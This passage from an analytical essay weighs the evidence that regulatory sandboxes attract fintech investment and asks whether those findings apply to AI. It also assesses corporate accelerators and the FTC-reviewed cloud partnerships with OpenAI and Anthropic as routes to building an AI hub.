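If this finding is right, it supports the 2018 chapter's argument more than a gain for sandbox participants alone would, because a hub needs a growing industry and a sandbox admits only a few dozen firms a year. But the evidence is thin, covering 23 industries for new companies and 18 for fundraising, and the effects are uneven over time. The fundraising effect was close to zero after three quarters and appeared only in the fourth.

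### Why the two studies differ

The studies compared different firms and used different models. Cornelli and colleagues drew their matched firms from a random sample of fintechs, whereas Hellmann and colleagues used a database of high-growth start-ups, many of which had qualified by attracting investment and so were harder to outperform. Cornelli and colleagues' main models also compared each firm with its own past, while Hellmann and colleagues controlled for differences between industries. Hellmann and colleagues also note that Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entry to vary with characteristics such as a firm's age and location.

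Spillovers may also explain part of the disagreement. Both teams matched sandbox firms with others in the same industry. If those firms also benefit from the sandbox, the gap between the two groups shrinks and the studies understate what participants gained. The staggered comparison has a milder form of the same problem, since firms waiting for a later cohort could learn from the earlier ones.

Together, the studies make it likely that the UK sandbox selected promising firms and plausible that it helped some of them raise money sooner. They don't justify a precise estimate of how much money a new sandbox would attract.

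### Comparisons between countries

Goo and Heo (2020), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, came closest to repeating the chapter's study with better methods. They compared nine countries that had introduced a sandbox, including the United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia, with nine that had not, including the United States, Germany and China. After a country introduced a sandbox, total venture investment in fintech rose by an average of 37.7% and the average size of an investment by 86.4%, but the number of investments did not rise significantly. Because the chapter also used a count, the study supports the chapter's general claim about money but does not confirm the pattern the chapter reported. Goo and Heo also treated an official announcement as the start of a sandbox, so part of what they measured may be a response to the announcement itself.

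The BIS study reports a larger change, with fintech investment nearly quadrupling as a share of GDP in the three years after a country opened a sandbox. Much of that would probably have happened anyway, because fintech fundraising worldwide grew by an average of 45% a year between 2010 and 2020, enough to triple the total in three years. Once the BIS economists controlled for each country's level of development and other economic conditions, investment was about 75% higher after a sandbox opened, and the number of deals per person was almost a quarter higher. This is still a large difference, but sandboxes may not have caused all of it, because governments may open them when they see that an industry is already growing quickly.

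Ojeda Plasencia's 2023 master's thesis on European countries, *Shopping for Convenience?*, found no significant relationship between sandboxes and equity funding for fintech from 2013 to 2021. A thesis carries less weight than the BIS study, but the result is a reason not to assume that every country will repeat the British experience.

### What funding cannot show

None of the funding results shows that consumers were better off, since a lender that hides its charges may still be very profitable for investors. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability, and the BIS study warns that more investment in fintech does not always benefit society.

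The FCA's stamp of approval could even mislead consumers. Hellmann and colleagues quote a 2018 Deloitte report, in which interviews with sandbox firms suggested that acceptance made them more credible to investors and customers. Investors can check a firm's accounts before relying on the FCA's judgement, but customers usually can't. If admission attracts money because people take it as a sign of quality, the riskwashing that Brown and Piroska describe becomes more plausible.

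Funding is also a poor measure of what regulators learned. A sandbox could attract a lot of investment without leading to any change in the rules. A regulator might also learn a lot from a test that exposed a dangerous product, even if the firm could not raise more money afterward. To measure learning, researchers would have to trace later rules and enforcement decisions back to particular tests.

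It is also uncertain whether the fintech results apply to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes that supporters of AI sandboxes cite the UK fundraising result, and it considers the schemes' success an open question. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* also takes its example of increased venture capital from fintech start-ups. In *Bridging governance and growth*, the Datasphere Initiative, a data governance organisation, suggests that acceptance into an AI sandbox can make a young company more credible and attractive to investors. This is plausible, but researchers would need to follow AI firms before and after entry to test it, as Cornelli and colleagues did in fintech.

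The effect may be smaller for AI than for fintech. Many AI companies don't need the kind of authorisation that the FCA's sandbox helped fintech firms get. AI in general also isn't short of investors. AI firms received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, according to OECD figures cited by the Datasphere Initiative. The fintech results are most likely to carry over to small companies whose products count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because they have compliance costs that a regulator's advice could reduce.

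Even these companies may find it easier to enter a sandbox than to use their products outside it. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) reports that companies often struggle to bring products developed in sandboxes into real-world use, particularly in another jurisdiction. A start-up could raise money on the strength of a successful test in Spain but still have to persuade a different authority before selling the same product in Britain.

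## Partnerships between established companies and AI startups

Fenwick and colleagues think governments trying to build an AI hub have put too much effort into raising venture capital and too little into bringing large companies and startups together. Their second strategy is meant to correct this.

### Three accounts of an innovation ecosystem

Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales begin with writers who tried to explain Silicon Valley so that other places could copy it. Victor Hwang and Greg Horowitt compare an innovation ecosystem to a rainforest. In such an ecosystem, new businesses grow out of the uncontrolled mixing of talent, capital, ideas and opportunities, whereas production in an industrial economy is planned.

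Brad Feld's "Boulder thesis" comes from the startup community in Boulder, Colorado. Feld thinks entrepreneurs must lead such a community, because governments, universities and investors can't do it for them. The entrepreneurs should commit to it for at least 20 years, welcome anyone who wants to take part, and hold regular events where new founders meet experienced ones.

Steve Case, a co-founder of the internet company AOL, lists seven participants: local government, universities, investors, support organisations, corporations, local media and the startups.

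Fenwick and colleagues add that policymakers tend to overlook incumbents, and that an AI ecosystem might work best if it were built around them. Case had already included corporations, but Fenwick and colleagues give them more weight. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with Feld's view that entrepreneurs should lead if a few large companies choose the startups, house them and control their access to customers.

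### The argument for partnerships

The case for partnerships rests on five premises:

1. Most startup ecosystems are not held back mainly by a lack of venture capital.
2. Incumbents have money, expertise and international distribution, but their hierarchical and closed organisation makes them slow.
3. Startups have flat organisations and a culture in which the best idea wins, but they need industry knowledge and a route to customers.
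4. Corporate accelerators, in which an established company supports startups for a fixed period, give each side what it lacks.
5. Accelerators that take no ownership stake earn more trust from founders.

Under the approach Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales recommend, an insurer that wants software to read claims would invite a startup in and let its founders work beside the claims staff every day. The insurer would concentrate on helping the startup and treat any benefit to itself as a by-product. If it later bought the startup, it would keep the founders in charge instead of absorbing the business. Fenwick and colleagues also warn against treating innovation as one department's job, since it depends on the culture of the whole company.

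The advice is sensible, but an accelerator does not change who makes decisions. The claims staff may love the software and still need approval from the legal, security and purchasing departments, where the slow hierarchy causes the most trouble. A company that takes the diagnosis seriously would also have to give someone a budget and the authority to buy.

Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales cite COSTA, a government-supported Dutch programme, as an example of public policy that encourages partnerships. Philips, KLM, Unilever and AkzoNobel joined, which shows that large companies were willing to take part. They report no results from the programme, so the example doesn't show whether startups benefited.

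### Is venture capital the missing ingredient?

Venture investment in Europe was falling at every stage when Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales wrote, and first-time deals were at their lowest in more than seven years. Governments had become the main investors in European startups after the financial crisis. The European Commission and the European Investment Fund were setting up a fund that would invest in venture capital funds. Public money would make up 25% of the total, to encourage private institutions to provide the rest. The EU was also revising its rules for venture funds, and investors could get tax breaks.

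Fenwick and colleagues doubt that more money will help much. They argue that a boom brings in investors who don't understand the business, and that founders who fear losing control to them prefer their own resources, grants, or loans from family and friends. They concede that funding a company this way exposes founders to more financial risk and that grants take a long time to obtain. This is a good argument against careless investors but a weaker one for the claim that capital is plentiful, because a founder who borrows from relatives may well be short of it.

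Their main evidence is that 46% of acquired AI companies had received venture capital, but this figure means little without the corresponding share for all AI startups. If 100 of 1,000 AI startups had venture capital, and buyers acquired 46 of those and 54 of the rest, they would have bought 46% of the funded startups but only 6% of the others. In that case, venture capital might have made a sale far more likely, or investors might have picked companies that buyers would have wanted anyway.

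They also contradict themselves, or nearly do, about where the acquired companies were based. Early in the chapter, they say these companies were mostly American and often based in Silicon Valley. Later, when arguing that other regions don't lack venture capital, they say most were based outside Silicon Valley, but the chart they cite counts deals without showing locations. These statements could both be true if Silicon Valley had more of the companies than any other place but fewer than half. Even so, a government in Lisbon or Fukuoka can't learn from a worldwide total whether its own startups have enough money.

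### What accelerators do for startups

Richter et al. (2018) noted in the year the chapter appeared that there had been little empirical research on corporate accelerators. Impink, Langburd Wright and Seamans (2025), in *Innovation on a Leash*, have since studied one technology company's programme. They used an algorithm trained on the programme's selection criteria to match startups it accepted with similar ones it rejected. Taking part increased a startup's later funding by more than 50%. The company's selectors may have noticed qualities in the founders that the data didn't capture, but rejected applicants are still a much better comparison than startups in general.

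This is good evidence that an accelerator can help. But participants also used about 9% more of the host's technology and took less part in other suppliers' ecosystems. A startup that builds its product on one company's tools may find it expensive to switch to another's.

The benefits were also uneven. Startups gained more if they already used the host's technology or came from countries with more entrepreneurial resources, and Impink and colleagues conclude that such programmes help companies that have enough technical ability and local financing. This is a problem for a strategy that plays down venture capital, because it suggests that accelerators complement local investors but can't replace them, so a region with few investors may gain least.

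A close fit with the host company also has a drawback. Among startups in German corporate accelerators, those in the same industry as their sponsor attracted more links to their websites, a rough sign of market attention, but raised less venture capital. Later investors may have worried that these startups depended too much on one company. Startups did better on both measures when former entrepreneurs ran the programme, which fits the chapter's emphasis on startup culture.

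### Whether the host should own a stake

Fenwick and colleagues give several reasons for an established company not to take equity in a startup it hosts. Nobody knows what an early AI startup is worth, and small stakes create legal and accounting work. Founders may fear that the host will take their technology or stop them from working with its rivals. If a host that owns a stake declines to invest again, other investors may take this as a bad sign.

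Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales use the example of Microsoft's accelerator, which took no equity and did not require a startup's product to fit with Microsoft's own. They learned this in a December 2016 interview with the accelerator's head of global communications. That person was a good source for the accelerator's policy, but not for whether founders trusted it.

A host can have a strong commercial interest in a startup without owning any of it. A cloud company, for example, profits for years if the startup becomes a regular customer. Arreola, Favre-Bonte and Tran, in *The Corporate Accelerator*, describe accelerators as a way for corporations to access startups' strategic resources. This makes it harder to believe that the host's benefit is usually a by-product.

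Equity can even bring the two sides' interests closer. A host with a stake gains when the startup wins another customer, including one of the host's competitors, whereas a host without a stake gains mainly when the startup is useful to it. Impink and colleagues studied only one company's programme, so they can't settle whether stakes help or hurt. A better test would follow startups before and after a host changed its policy on taking equity.

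### Partnerships at the frontier

The largest partnerships between incumbents and AI developers look very different from the arm's-length model. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

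In each case the cloud company invests billions of dollars and acquires equity or a right to profits. The developer promises to spend a large part of the investment on the same company's cloud services, so the investor gets much of its money back as sales. FTC staff call this "circular spending". One cloud company reasoned that its risk was limited because it could rent the computers to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

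The sums have since grown enormously. The figures in the last column of the table come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and 24matins (2026), *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*.

| Partnership | Investment by January 2025 | Developer's cloud commitment by January 2025 | Cloud commitment reported in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
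| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | $250 billion in additional purchases planned |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Amazon had invested $18 billion in the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

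The contracts FTC staff studied also gave the cloud companies access to sensitive information. Some could see details of their partner's models, and one received weekly revenue figures. One company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another agreement effectively prevented the developer from releasing a model independently before it was available on the partner's cloud. These findings support some founders' worry that a corporate partner will learn their business and then compete with them, since the FTC notes that all three cloud companies develop their own AI models.

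Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive startups of key inputs. The staff report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and two commissioners dissented from it in part. Still, it raises the possibility that an ecosystem built around incumbents could protect them. Fenwick and colleagues never consider this, though they criticise cautious regulators for protecting incumbents.

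Some of these partnerships have since loosened. Microsoft lost its exclusive access to OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports that Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%. Anthropic now buys computing from Microsoft as well as Amazon and Google. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies are expected to hold after Anthropic's share offering. Their shares will generally carry no votes.

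However, a partner can have influence without votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Established companies have also come to depend on the startups. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

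These deals support the premise that AI companies need what incumbents have, including distribution. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy AI models through a cloud company, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. But the deals don't support the case for partnerships without equity. The chapter's advice could still be right for the kind of company it was written for, a ten-person startup in a six-month programme.

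### Which companies still need capital

Frontier developers need far more money than any accelerator can offer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The claim that capital is not what startups lack is false for these companies. Fenwick and colleagues were right that incumbents would matter. They expected incumbents to contribute mainly knowledge and contacts, but at the frontier their money and data centres have mattered at least as much.

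The claim is more plausible for a company that applies AI to a particular job. A startup that checks loan agreements can pay to use somebody else's model instead of training its own. It may have more trouble finding real agreements to test on, a bank willing to be its first customer, and someone who knows how lenders work. An established company can help with all of these. The startup still needs some capital to pay its staff until customers arrive, but a few million dollars may be enough.

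Most regions that want an AI hub have a better chance of attracting companies of this kind than of hosting the next frontier developer. The chapter obscures this choice because it defines AI broadly and recommends the same partnerships for both kinds of company. The difference was easier to overlook in 2018, before the multibillion-dollar partnerships began.

### Do the two strategies reinforce each other?

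Fenwick and colleagues expect regulation, investment and the ecosystem to strengthen one another. They argue that a working ecosystem in turn gives policymakers the know-how to regulate more flexibly.

The evidence is strongest for the step from regulation to investment, where the studies of the UK sandbox make some effect plausible. The chapter has no measurements for the rest of the loop. The loop's strength matters because a loop can reinforce itself and still fade out. Suppose a new sandbox attracts €100 million, and every €100 million invested brings in another €30 million in the next round. The rounds are worth €100 million, €30 million, €9 million and so on, and the total never exceeds about €143 million. Each round would have to bring in as much as the one before for investment to continue at the same rate without further help.

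Some of the benefit will also go to other places. A startup can raise money at home and then move to San Francisco, or sell itself to a foreign buyer who moves the team. Competing governments can copy a regulatory sandbox, as regulators in Australia, Singapore and Abu Dhabi were already doing when the chapter appeared, which makes it hard for any one place to keep its advantage.

Fenwick and colleagues judge regulation by first-time venture investment, but then doubt that venture capital is what ecosystems lack. These positions are compatible if investment is a sign of success. But the loop requires investment to be a cause of success as well, and the more they play down venture capital, the weaker that part of the loop becomes.

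Counting venture-backed companies could also make a success of the second strategy look like a failure. If 30 AI startups in a region worked with local manufacturers, gave up no equity and relied on revenue from customers, they would be close to the ecosystem the chapter recommends but add nothing to the count. A government following both strategies would need other measures, such as how many startups win a paying customer besides their corporate host and how many are still in the region five years later.

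A sandbox might help partnerships more directly than through the venture capital loop. A bank may refuse to work with a startup because it fears its regulator will object, and a supervised test lets the bank find out before it commits. Fenwick and colleagues come close to this idea when they say that sandboxes let incumbents and startups learn together and could change how incumbents think. This link between the two strategies is more convincing than the one through venture capital because it would work even if no outside investor took an interest.
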